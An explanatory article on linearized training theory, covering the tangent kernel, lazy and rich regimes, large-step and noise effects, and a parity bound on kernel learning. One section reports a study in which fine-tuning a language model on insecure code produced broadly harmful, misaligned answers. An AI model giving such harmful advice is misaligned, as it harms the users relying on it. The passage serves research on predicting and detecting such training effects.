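# How Far Linearized Training Theory Can Predict Which Behaviours Large Models Acquire

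## What is linearized training theory?

Linearized training theory is a branch of the mathematics of neural networks. It predicts what training will produce by replacing the network with a simpler model that is linear in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For some kinds of training, it gives a formula for the trained network's output on any input before anyone runs the training. Researchers first developed the theory in 2018 for very wide networks that start from random weights. They have since applied parts of it to language models, where it bears on how much a developer can know in advance about the behaviours that a round of training will instil. That depends on how closely the linear model tracks the real network and on what the developer wants to predict.

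### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x may be an image or text, and θ stands for the weights, which are numbers. A large language model has billions of them. The output is one or more numbers. A language model outputs a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

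Training adjusts the weights. A loss L(θ) measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones on a set of training examples; the squared loss, for instance, is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

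The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Language models go through several rounds of training. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by restricting each weight update to a low-rank matrix, which takes far fewer numbers to specify than a full one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

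These equations are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding training to complexity rather than opacity, because a great many weights interact nonlinearly. Linearization removes the nonlinearity in the weights.

### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

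Suppose training starts at weights θ₀. For weights θ close to θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion of elementary calculus gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The term f(x; θ₀) is the output before training. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each weight, and θ − θ₀ lists how far each weight has moved. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Linearized training replaces the network with the right-hand side of this formula.

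The linearized model approximates the network well as long as the weights stay close to their initial values. For example, the single-weight network f(x; θ) = θ²x, with θ₀ = 1, has the expansion x + 2x(θ − 1). If training moves the weight to 1.1, the true output is 1.21x and the approximation gives 1.20x. If training moves the weight to 2, the true output is 4x and the approximation gives 3x. The linearized model is linear in the weights but need not be linear in the input. In a real network, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on x in a complicated way, so the linearized network can still fit complicated functions of x.

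The approximation also shows how training on one input changes the output on another. Take one gradient step on a single training example x′. The step moves the weights by −η times the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x′, times ∇f(x′; θ₀). Putting that movement into the expansion gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η · K(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The quantity K(x, x′) is the tangent kernel, often called the neural tangent kernel or NTK. If it is large and positive, a step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. If it is near zero, the step barely changes the output at x, and if it is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions. For a network with many outputs, K(x, x′) is a small matrix instead of a number. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call a kernel computed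 from an actual finite network the empirical tangent kernel, to distinguish it from the kernel derived for infinitely wide networks. The finite network's starting weights may be random or pretrained.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses images of handwritten digits to show how training on one image changes a network's predictions for others. After one deliberately large training step on a picture of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" for that picture, as intended. It did the same for a picture of a 9, which has a similar shape, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. The kernel is large between the 4 and the 9 but small between the 4 and the 0.

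### What training produces under squared loss

With squared loss, the slope of the loss at a training point is simply the current error there, the output minus the label. Collect the outputs on the n training points into a list f, the labels into a list y, and the kernel values between all pairs of training points into an n × n matrix K. If the steps are very small, training becomes a continuous process, and (with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time) the outputs obey

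df/dt = −K(f − y)

Because the linearized network has a fixed gradient, K never changes, and this equation has an exact solution. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training points that K scales by some factor, its eigenvalue λ, without mixing it with any other pattern. An error along an eigenvector therefore shrinks as e^(−λt), so patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear sooner in training.

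For an arbitrary input x, let k(x) be the row of kernel values between x and each training point. Provided that K has an inverse, the output at time t is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the starting output at x and f₀ the list of starting outputs on the training points. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − f₀). This is kernel regression, a statistical method much older than the theory, which predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to the stored examples. Nothing in the formula requires running gradient descent. Someone who has the starting outputs, the labels and the kernel can calculate the whole course of training, including its end. Language models usually train on a different loss, the cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct token. Linearization works there too, but this closed formula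 does not carry over, and one has to solve the equation for the outputs numerically.

Eigenvalues can differ widely. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed the leading eigenvectors for 512 handwritten digits, using a network with 10,000 units in each hidden layer. The largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a pattern that was almost constant across the images, and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error common to all the images would shrink about 42 times as fast as an error along the second pattern. Jacot and colleagues then trained networks on a target that differed from their starting function only along that second pattern. Under the linear theory, the outputs should move in a straight line to such a target. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones followed that line more closely.

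The eigenvalues act as a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with curve fitting. When gradient descent fits noisy data with a standard family of polynomials, the low-degree polynomials have larger eigenvalues, so the fit uses them first and uses high-degree ones only for what remains. Jacot and colleagues conclude that stopping training early can keep the signal and leave out some of the noise, because small eigenvalues often belong to the noisier patterns.

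### A two-point example

The whole calculation fits on a page when there are only two training points. Suppose that every output starts at zero and that the kernel matrix is

K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each of the two training points has kernel value 2 with itself and 1 with the other. The kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common three times as fast as it learns how they differ. Let a test point have kernel values k = (1, 0.5) with the two training points.

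Take the labels (1, 1) first. They lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, so K⁻¹ divides them by 3, and the test output is

(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 3 × (1 − e^(−3t)) = 0.5 (1 − e^(−3t))

The labels (1, −1) lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so K⁻¹ leaves them as they are, and the test output is

(1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.5 (1 − e^(−t))

| Time | Test output, labels (1, 1) | Test output, labels (1, −1) |
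|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| End of training | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test output ends at 0.5 in both runs, although at time 0.5 it is about twice as large in one run as in the other. The test point's kernel values, (1, 0.5), are exactly half of the first training point's row, (2, 1), so the test output is always half the output at the first training point, whose label is 1 in both runs. The second label therefore affects how quickly the test output reaches 0.5 but not the final value, even though the kernel value between the second training point and the test point is not zero. A large kernel value between a training example and a test input does not guarantee that the example affects the final output, because other examples may already account for its effect.

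### The lazy and rich regimes

The founding results of linearized training theory describe a case in which real networks behave like linearized ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel stops depending on the random draw of the starting weights and stays constant throughout training. The following year, Lee and colleagues showed that this makes a wide enough network follow its own first-order Taylor expansion in the weights. They also found close agreement between real and linearized networks at practical sizes.

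The real and the linearized network always behave almost identically at the very start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used "lazy training" for the less expected case in which they do so until training stops. In the lazy regime, the loss falls substantially while the network's gradients, and hence the kernel, barely change. Each weight changes very little, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output.

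The opposite case is the rich regime, in which the kernel changes substantially during training and adapts to the task. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, argue that this regime is more relevant for understanding why deep networks succeed. The rich regime goes together with feature learning, a change in what the network's internal units or directions represent. The one-weight network above can show both kinds of behaviour. Its kernel, 4θ²xx′, grows by about a fifth when the weight moves from 1 to 1.1 and quadruples when it moves from 1 to 2. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to the bending of a material. A small force deforms the material in proportion and leaves its internal structure intact, while a larger force rearranges that structure. A network's regime depends on its width and the scale of its starting weights,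 among other things.

### Three strengths of claim

The claim that the tangent kernel predicts training can mean different things. The most ambitious version is a *fixed-kernel prediction*, a forecast of the trained network that uses the kernel at the start of training and nothing later. The closed formula above is one such prediction. It gives the network's output on every input at every time, and it is exact if the kernel stays fixed. If the kernel changes during training, the formula describes a different network from the one that was trained.

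A *first-step prediction* uses the direction of the first gradient update as a guide to where training will end. It needs no matrix inverse and no complete kernel, so it is feasible for a large model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion weights. The fine-tuning data was code with security holes. Nadaf forecast changes in a margin on unrelated prompts, defined as the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one. Nadaf calculated how far the first update would push each margin, then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins at six points up to step 375. Across groups of prompts, the forecast and actual movements had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation arises because the margin moves more easily on some prompts than on others, whether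 the model is fine-tuned on the insecure code or on the same code presented as educational material. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the insecure code in particular than it first appears.

A prediction from the first training step can also be wrong when the network is perfectly linear. In the two-point example, the test output initially rises at a rate of 1.5 with the labels (1, 1) and 0.5 with the labels (1, −1). A forecast from the first step would therefore put the first run far ahead, but both runs end at the same output. A first-step prediction can also succeed outside the lazy regime, in a network whose kernel changes, if later updates keep pushing in roughly the same direction as the first.

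The *step-by-step account* holds more widely than the other claims but is the least like a forecast. It describes each small update using the kernel at that moment, and the kernel can change between updates. Woodworth and colleagues note that gradient descent depends locally only on the first-order approximation, so this description holds in both the rich and lazy regimes. Ren writes the change in a classifier's log-probabilities on one example, after a step on another, as the product of three factors and −η, where η is the learning rate. One factor is the gap between the current prediction and the label on the training example, which drives the change. Another is the empirical tangent kernel, which determines how a step on one example affects the other. The third adjusts for the fact that probabilities must sum to one. The neglected error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

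To draw conclusions about many steps, Ren assumes that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable, a much weaker condition than a fixed kernel. Over 1,000 passes through a set of handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a great deal after the first 30 passes, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed roughly the same. An argument based on this assumption can explain why certain outputs rise or fall together, but it generally cannot predict their final values.

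The steps of an entire training run can also be added up. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that, in the limit of very small steps, the final output at x equals the starting output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. The similarity measure in that sum is the "path kernel", which is the tangent kernel accumulated along the path the weights took. The theorem covers any differentiable model, but computing the path kernel requires training the network to find the path. The theorem does not justify Domingos's doubt about the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data, because the gradients in the path kernel come from weights that training has already altered, and the kernel therefore includes whatever features the network has learned.

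### Four things to predict

Claims about prediction also differ in their target. The easiest is usually the *loss*, a single average over many examples. Much of the recent success of deep learning theory has been in predicting quantities of this kind. Simon and colleagues describe the field as mainly concerned with coarse aggregate statistics, and Lavie and colleagues review the scaling laws by which performance improves predictably with model size, data and computation. But the loss alone does not determine a model's outputs on individual examples. In the two-point example, the training loss ends at zero in both runs, while the output at the second training point ends at 1 in one run and −1 in the other.

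Predicting the *answer to a given prompt* is harder, but it is what the kernel formula does most directly, since the formula returns an output for any input. A language model directly outputs only probabilities for the next token, while an answer is a long sequence of tokens, each depending on those before it. A forecast may get the probability of one particular answer about right and still fail to identify the answer the model will write.

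A *broad disposition* is a tendency that shows up across many prompts, such as flattery or a readiness to give harmful advice. One example is emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code. To measure a disposition, researchers have to choose a set of prompts, collect the model's free answers and decide which of them count. Nadaf used a second language model as the judge, and the results show that this target can rank two training sets differently from the previous one. The first update on insecure code pushed the margins towards harmful answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational framing. After fine-tuning, however, the judge found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases for the models trained on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the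 educational version.

The hardest thing to predict is a *learned goal*, an outcome that a trained model pursues consistently across situations, including ones absent from training. Two models with different goals may give identical answers to every prompt on a test list and differ only in situations the list leaves out. The kernel formula can in principle predict outputs in those situations too, if the linear approximation still holds. But it does not identify which situations would distinguish the two goals, and it has no rule for deciding when a pattern of actions amounts to pursuing an outcome.

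## When is the linear approximation accurate?

Whether the linear approximation holds throughout training depends partly on the width of the layers, the scale of the output, and how the initial weights and learning rate vary with width, all of which a developer chooses beforehand. A run that starts in the lazy regime can also leave it later because of large steps, noise or long training.

### Why a wide network can change while its weights barely move

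Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number x as input:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

Each unit multiplies the input by its weight uᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, and adds the result to the output with weight vᵢ. All the weights start as independent random numbers of order one. The n terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their sum has size about √n, and the factor 1/√n brings the starting output to order one.

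The slope of the output with respect to any one weight is about 1/√n, so a gradient step with a learning rate of order one moves each weight by about 1/√n. Each movement changes the output by the slope times the movement, or about 1/n. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so these changes add up to a change of order one. With n = 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001, yet the output moves by about 1. Random movements of the same size would shift the output by only about 0.01, because most of their contributions would cancel.

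The linear approximation omits the terms in which two weight changes are multiplied together. These terms are about 1/√n × 1/√n × 1/√n for a single unit, and at most about 1/√n when summed over all n units. The error therefore vanishes as the network widens, while the change in the output does not. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) applies the same calculation to the hidden units. Each unit's activation changes by about 1/√n, and in the infinite-width limit the similarity between the hidden representations of any two inputs does not change during training, so the network fits its data using the features given by its random initial weights.

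### The scale of the output

Width is only one way to reach the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues derive a more general criterion by comparing two effects of a small gradient step: the fraction by which the loss falls, and the fraction by which the network's gradient changes. Training is lazy when the first is much larger than the second. For squared loss, this holds when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖² ≪ 1

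Here ‖f₀ − y‖ is the distance from the starting outputs to the targets, ∇f₀ is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the curvature ∇²f₀ measures how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. To reach the targets, the weights must move by roughly ‖f₀ − y‖ / ‖∇f₀‖. Multiplying this distance by the curvature gives the change in the gradient along the way, and dividing that change by the gradient's size gives the fractional change, κ.

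The one-weight network θ²x illustrates the criterion. At θ = 1 and x = 1, the gradient and the curvature are both 2, so κ is half the distance from the output to the target. For a target of 1.21, κ is about 0.1 and the kernel grows by only about a fifth during training. If the target is 4, κ rises to 1.5 and the kernel quadruples.

Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both the gradient and the curvature by α. Because κ has the squared gradient in its denominator, it shrinks as 1/α. This requires the starting output to stay near zero, since otherwise the distance to the target would grow too. Chizat and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the starting output from the model. In the one-weight example, that gives α(θ² − 1) with a target of 3. With α = 1, the weight must still travel from 1 to 2. With α = 100, it travels only to 1.015 and the kernel grows by 3 per cent, even though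 the network is no wider. In many networks, larger starting weights have the same effect, because multiplying every weight in a network of q layers by λ multiplies the output by λ^q.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large κ may still be lazy. It also describes the network only near its starting weights.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether ordinary image networks train lazily. They trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and raised α in steps from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped and then levelled off. In a second experiment with widened networks, VGG-11 reached 89.7 per cent on test images with normal training and 61.7 per cent in the lazy regime. Another architecture, ResNet, fell from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent. Slow optimization explains part of this gap, since the lazy networks reached only 61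 and 55 per cent on their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear model, in which errors along some eigenvectors shrink extremely slowly. Even so, the results indicate that these networks normally train well outside the lazy regime.

### Width without laziness

Width and output scale come together in a bound that Chizat and colleagues give for networks with one hidden layer. If the output is s(n) times the sum over n units, the expected κ is at most of the order of

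1/√n + 1/(n · s(n))

Both terms go to zero as the network widens if s(n) = 1/√n, as in the network above. With s(n) = 1/n, the second term stays at 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training.

Yang and Hu prove that this contrast holds for deeper networks. They consider every parametrization, meaning a scheme in which the size of each layer's starting weights, a fixed multiplier on each layer and the learning rate are powers of the width n. They exclude those in which activations or outputs grow without bound as n increases, and those in which the output never changes. In the infinite-width limit of each remaining parametrization, either the last hidden layer's representation of an input changes by an amount that does not vanish, or the network's function evolves by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

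The difference comes down to how much each hidden unit has to move. The output changes by roughly the number of units, times the size of each output weight, times the change in each unit. For a width of 10,000, the orders of magnitude are:

| | Tangent-kernel scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each output weight | 1/√n = 0.01 | 1/n = 0.0001 |
| Change in each hidden unit | 1/√n = 0.01 | 1 |
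| Resulting change in the output | 1 | 1 |

With smaller output weights, the hidden units must change substantially before the output can. Yang and Hu use this to define the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Starting from the usual random weights, μP divides the output by √n, keeps the learning rate constant as width grows, and rescales the first layer so that it too learns at a useful speed. It is the only stable scheme they consider in which every layer's updates have the largest effect that stability allows. Under μP, the starting output tends to zero as width grows. According to Simon and colleagues, the best learning rate under μP stays nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

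Width alone therefore does not make a model lazy. Woodworth and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different model, a product of two weight matrices with inner width k. If the starting outputs have size σ, the model approaches the kernel (lazy) regime when σ√k is large and the rich regime when it is small. Widening the model at a fixed σ makes it lazier, but if the starting outputs shrink faster than 1/√k, the model moves toward the rich regime as it widens. They prove this for a restricted class of training data, and their experiments on filling in the missing entries of a matrix show the same pattern.

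Yang and Hu's theorem covers fully connected networks with particular smooth nonlinearities, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random sample of the data. The number of steps must not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which is commonly used for language models. The theorem applies to the infinite-width limit, and a real network of finite width can fall anywhere between the kernel and feature-learning regimes.

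Most developers do not use μP. They use standard random starting weights and one learning rate for all layers, which they tune again at each model size. Yang and Hu show that under this practice the learning rate must shrink as 1/n to keep the outputs finite as the width n grows, and that the limit is then a kernel method. The best learning rate in practice shrinks far more slowly, often roughly as 1/√n, so this result does not establish that very large models trained in the standard way are nearly lazy.

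*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces the discrepancy to the loss function. Under squared loss, if the output grows with the width n, so does the error, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the output scores affect training only through the probabilities computed from them, which lie between 0 and 1, so the scores can grow without limit while the gradients and hidden activations stay bounded. Haas and colleagues prove that this happens for learning rates that shrink more slowly than 1/n but at least as fast as 1/√n. At 1/√n, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width.

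In tests, neither of two rival explanations accounted for the large learning rates. One was that weight updates and activations become less aligned in finite networks, and the other was that a brief early instability later corrects itself. The proof covers fully connected networks trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps. For GPT-style language models, the evidence is experimental but supports the same conclusion. Because language models train on cross-entropy, their great width is no reason to expect pretraining to be lazy.

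### Two perfect fits that disagree

A lazy and a rich run can both fit the training data perfectly and still give different answers elsewhere. Woodworth and colleagues study this in a diagonal linear network, whose output is

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

(shown here with two inputs). The network can express only linear functions of x, but it is not linear in its weights u and v. Suppose that the training set contains a single example, the input (2, 1) with label 2. A perfect fit requires only that

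2β₁ + β₂ = 2

and infinitely many pairs (β₁, β₂) satisfy this equation. Let all four weights start at the same value α, so that both coefficients start at zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which gives

β₁ = α²(e^(2z) − e^(−2z)) and β₂ = α²(e^z − e^(−z))

where z measures the accumulated push of training and rises until the equation holds. If α is large, a small z is enough. For small z, both exponential expressions are nearly proportional to their exponents, so β₁ is twice β₂ and the solution is (0.8, 0.4). If α is small, z must become large. Then e^(2z) dwarfs e^z, the first coefficient does almost all the work, and the solution approaches (1, 0).

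Solving the equations for four starting values gives:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂, the output at (0, 1) | Final kernel ÷ starting kernel, at the training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 3,990 |

All four networks have zero training loss, but on the input (0, 1) the first outputs 0.4 and the last outputs almost 0. The fixed-kernel formula predicts 0.4 in every row, because α changes only the size of the starting kernel, which cancels out of the final prediction. This prediction is right in the first row, close in the second and badly wrong in the last two.

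Among the solutions that fit the data perfectly, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients in the limit of large starting weights (the lazy limit). In the limit of small starting weights (the rich limit), it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few inputs. This helps on tasks where only a few inputs matter, and no fixed kernel can reproduce it. Woodworth and colleagues also derive the exact quantity that training minimizes for any α in between. The outcome in this model is therefore still predictable outside the lazy regime, but predicting it takes a formula built for this particular network. If the starting weights differ from one another, their relative sizes affect the lazy solution but not the rich one.

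Small starting weights also make training slower. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) finds an early plateau in which the loss hardly changes. The loss then falls on a timescale proportional to log(1/α), as the network learns the coefficients one after another.

### Large steps

The formulas so far assume very small steps. With a finite learning rate η and squared loss, each step multiplies a linearized model's error along a kernel eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step, and the linear model diverges.

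Real networks routinely reach this threshold without diverging. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. As Simon and colleagues describe, when a typical network trains by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. Oscillations along the sharpest direction push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Under squared loss, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue also rises and then hovers, which a fixed-kernel prediction leaves out.

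The kernel's eigenvectors change as well as its eigenvalues. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, measure how well the kernel matches the training labels y, using

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The alignment is high when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the patterns that the network learns fastest. Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, starting from the same weights with different learning rates and stopping at roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates produced kernels that were better aligned with the labels.

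Most of the gain in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In one run, the alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, fell by 0.021 over the next fifteen steps as the sharpness rose, and then rose by 0.019 over three steps as the sharpness fell again. A small vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues also found evidence that falling sharpness causes the alignment to rise, which the timing alone would not establish. Adding an explicit penalty on sharpness raised the alignment, and they derived the effect mathematically for a two-layer linear network. A difference in learning rate alone can therefore lead two runs with the same data and the same starting kernel to different final kernels.

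### Gradient noise

SGD adds noise to every step, and noise can also end the lazy regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network that multiplies its input by a matrix of first-layer weights and then by a row of second-layer weights. The network starts with weights that would normally keep a wide network lazy. At every step, training either adds a fixed amount σ to the label or subtracts σ from it.

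The proof rests on a quantity that infinitely small steps would leave unchanged. For each hidden unit, let w be its vector of first-layer weights and a its single second-layer weight. With very small steps, ‖w‖² − a² stays constant. A finite step with learning rate η on an input x with error r changes it by

η²r²(a²‖x‖² − (w · x)²)

In a wide network a starts out tiny, so the second term in the brackets dominates and the change is nearly always negative. Each step therefore shrinks the first-layer weights slightly. Without label noise, the shrinking stops once the network fits its data, because the error r goes to zero. Label noise keeps r from settling at zero, so the shrinking continues until the weights have moved too far for the linear approximation to hold. The number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/(σ²η²), so halving the learning rate makes the lazy phase last four times as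 long. After the lazy phase, the hidden units gradually line up with the true solution.

Zhang and colleagues observed the same decline in first-layer weights in a deeper image network trained on 64 photographs with noisy labels. However, their theorem concerns deliberately added label noise, which behaves differently from the ordinary noise of SGD. Ordinary noise comes from sampling the data, and under squared loss it disappears once the network fits every example exactly.

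Noise also does not necessarily change what a network in the rich regime learns. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn the components of a target matrix one at a time, from largest to smallest. Adding SGD noise made each component take longer to learn but did not change their order. The derivation assumes that the weights of successive layers are balanced and already aligned with the target, but experiments without those assumptions gave qualitatively the same result. The paper also cites earlier work on diagonal networks in which noise does steer training towards solutions that use fewer inputs, so the effect seems to depend on the architecture.

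### Depth relative to width

The infinite-width results assume a fixed number of layers as the width grows. Adding layers makes training less lazy, because the output becomes a product of more weights. Suppose the one-weight example used θ^D instead of θ², where D stands for depth, and the output were again trained from 1 to 4. The kernel would grow by a factor of 4 when D = 2, 6.3 when D = 3 and 12 when D = 10. Woodworth and colleagues find a related effect in diagonal networks. Getting close to the rich limit can require exponentially small starting weights with two layers, but moderately small ones are enough with three or more.

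When depth and width grow together, the outcome can depend on their ratio, which Simon and colleagues list among the quantities theorists now study in networks without skip connections. Transformers have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In these networks, the infinite-depth limit depends on how strongly each layer's contribution is scaled down. Scaling by 1/depth and by 1/√depth leads to different solutions in realistic models, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit matters more. A developer therefore cannot yet tell from a transformer's depth and width how lazy its training will be.

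### Training time

Small departures from linearity can accumulate over a long training run. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between a network and its linearization by a quantity proportional to K²/α, where K is roughly the number of steps and α is the output scale. A run ten times as long therefore needs an output scale a hundred times as large for the same guarantee. The bound is pessimistic when the network has enough weights to fit any labels and starts with zero output, because the gap then stays proportional to 1/α however long training lasts.

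Training length also explains an apparent conflict with Yang and Hu's theorem. In some two-layer networks, if the learning rate is slightly too large for the linear model, the loss rises at first while the sharpness falls, and then training proceeds normally with a changed kernel. The number of steps in this initial phase grows with the logarithm of the width, but the theorem covers only a fixed number of steps as width grows.

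Nishiyama and Imaizumi calculate when a diagonal network turns from lazy to rich if training includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls every weight towards zero. With unlimited data, each coefficient w with true value w* follows the equation

dw/dt = −√(w² + α⁴e^(−2λt)) · (w − w*) − λw

The square root sets the speed at which the coefficient approaches its true value. If the starting weights α are large, the square root is at first almost exactly α² for every coefficient, so the network behaves like a linear model and fits its data in a time of about 1/α². Weight decay slowly erases the influence of the starting weights. At time 2 log(α)/λ, the term α⁴e^(−2λt) has fallen to 1 and is no longer much larger than w². From then on, each coefficient's speed depends on its own size. Small coefficients shrink under the decay while large ones persist, and the network moves to a solution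 that uses few inputs.

The two phases can be far apart in time. With α = 10 and λ = 0.01, the network fits its data by a time of about 0.01 and enters the rich phase at about 460. Raising α to 100 only doubles the delay, to about 920. When training examples are scarce, the lazy solution fits them but does poorly on new inputs. Test performance then improves abruptly at the transition, long after the network has fitted the training data. Researchers call this grokking. Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive the timing from an approximate expansion rather than a full proof, and their simulations agree with it.

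A linear forecast for such a network could be accurate at every check for most of the run and still be wrong about the end. A penalty that pulls the weights toward their starting values rather than toward zero, as in some fine-tuning methods, would tend to keep the approximation accurate. Without weight decay, the second phase never occurs in this model, and a network with large starting weights keeps its lazy solution however long it trains.

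## What can networks learn that a fixed kernel cannot?

For some targets, every fixed kernel needs far more examples than a network that learns features. The standard example is the parity function, for which this limit on kernels has a short proof.

### The parity bound

Suppose an input x has d bits, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A parity function multiplies a few chosen bits. For instance, x₂x₇x₃₁ is +1 when an even number of those three bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. With d = 50, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 parities of three bits. One of them is the target, and the learner has to find it from labelled examples.

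The inner product of two functions here is the average of their product over all inputs. The square of a parity is always 1, so each parity has length 1. If two parities differ, some bit appears in only one of them. That bit is +1 as often as −1, whatever the other bits are, so the product of the two parities averages to zero. The 19,600 parities are therefore perpendicular unit vectors.

A kernel predictor trained on inputs x₁, …, xₙ has the form

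f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The labels affect only the coefficients c. The functions K(x, xᵢ) depend on the inputs and the kernel, so the predictor always lies in a space W of at most n dimensions, which is fixed before any label arrives. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The best approximation to a parity χ within W is its projection Pχ, which leaves a squared error of 1 − ‖Pχ‖².
2. If u₁, …, uₙ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning W, then ‖Pχ‖² is the sum of the squared inner products ⟨uᵢ, χ⟩².
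3. For any one uᵢ, the squares ⟨uᵢ, χ⟩² add up to at most 1 over all the parities, because the components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions cannot have a larger total.
4. Over all N parities, the projections therefore capture a total of at most n. The average squared error is at least 1 − n/N.

With n = 1,000 and N = 19,600, the average error is at least 0.949. A learner that always guesses zero has an error of 1, so 1,000 examples remove at most about 5 per cent of it. Reducing the average error to 0.1 takes at least 17,640 examples. (A nonzero starting output adds at most one dimension to W and barely changes these numbers.)

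*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a slightly more general version of this argument and traces it to work from 1993. The bound holds even if the learner chooses the n inputs, as long as it chooses them all before seeing any labels. The bound applies to every kernel, including the tangent kernel of a network of any width or depth at its starting weights.

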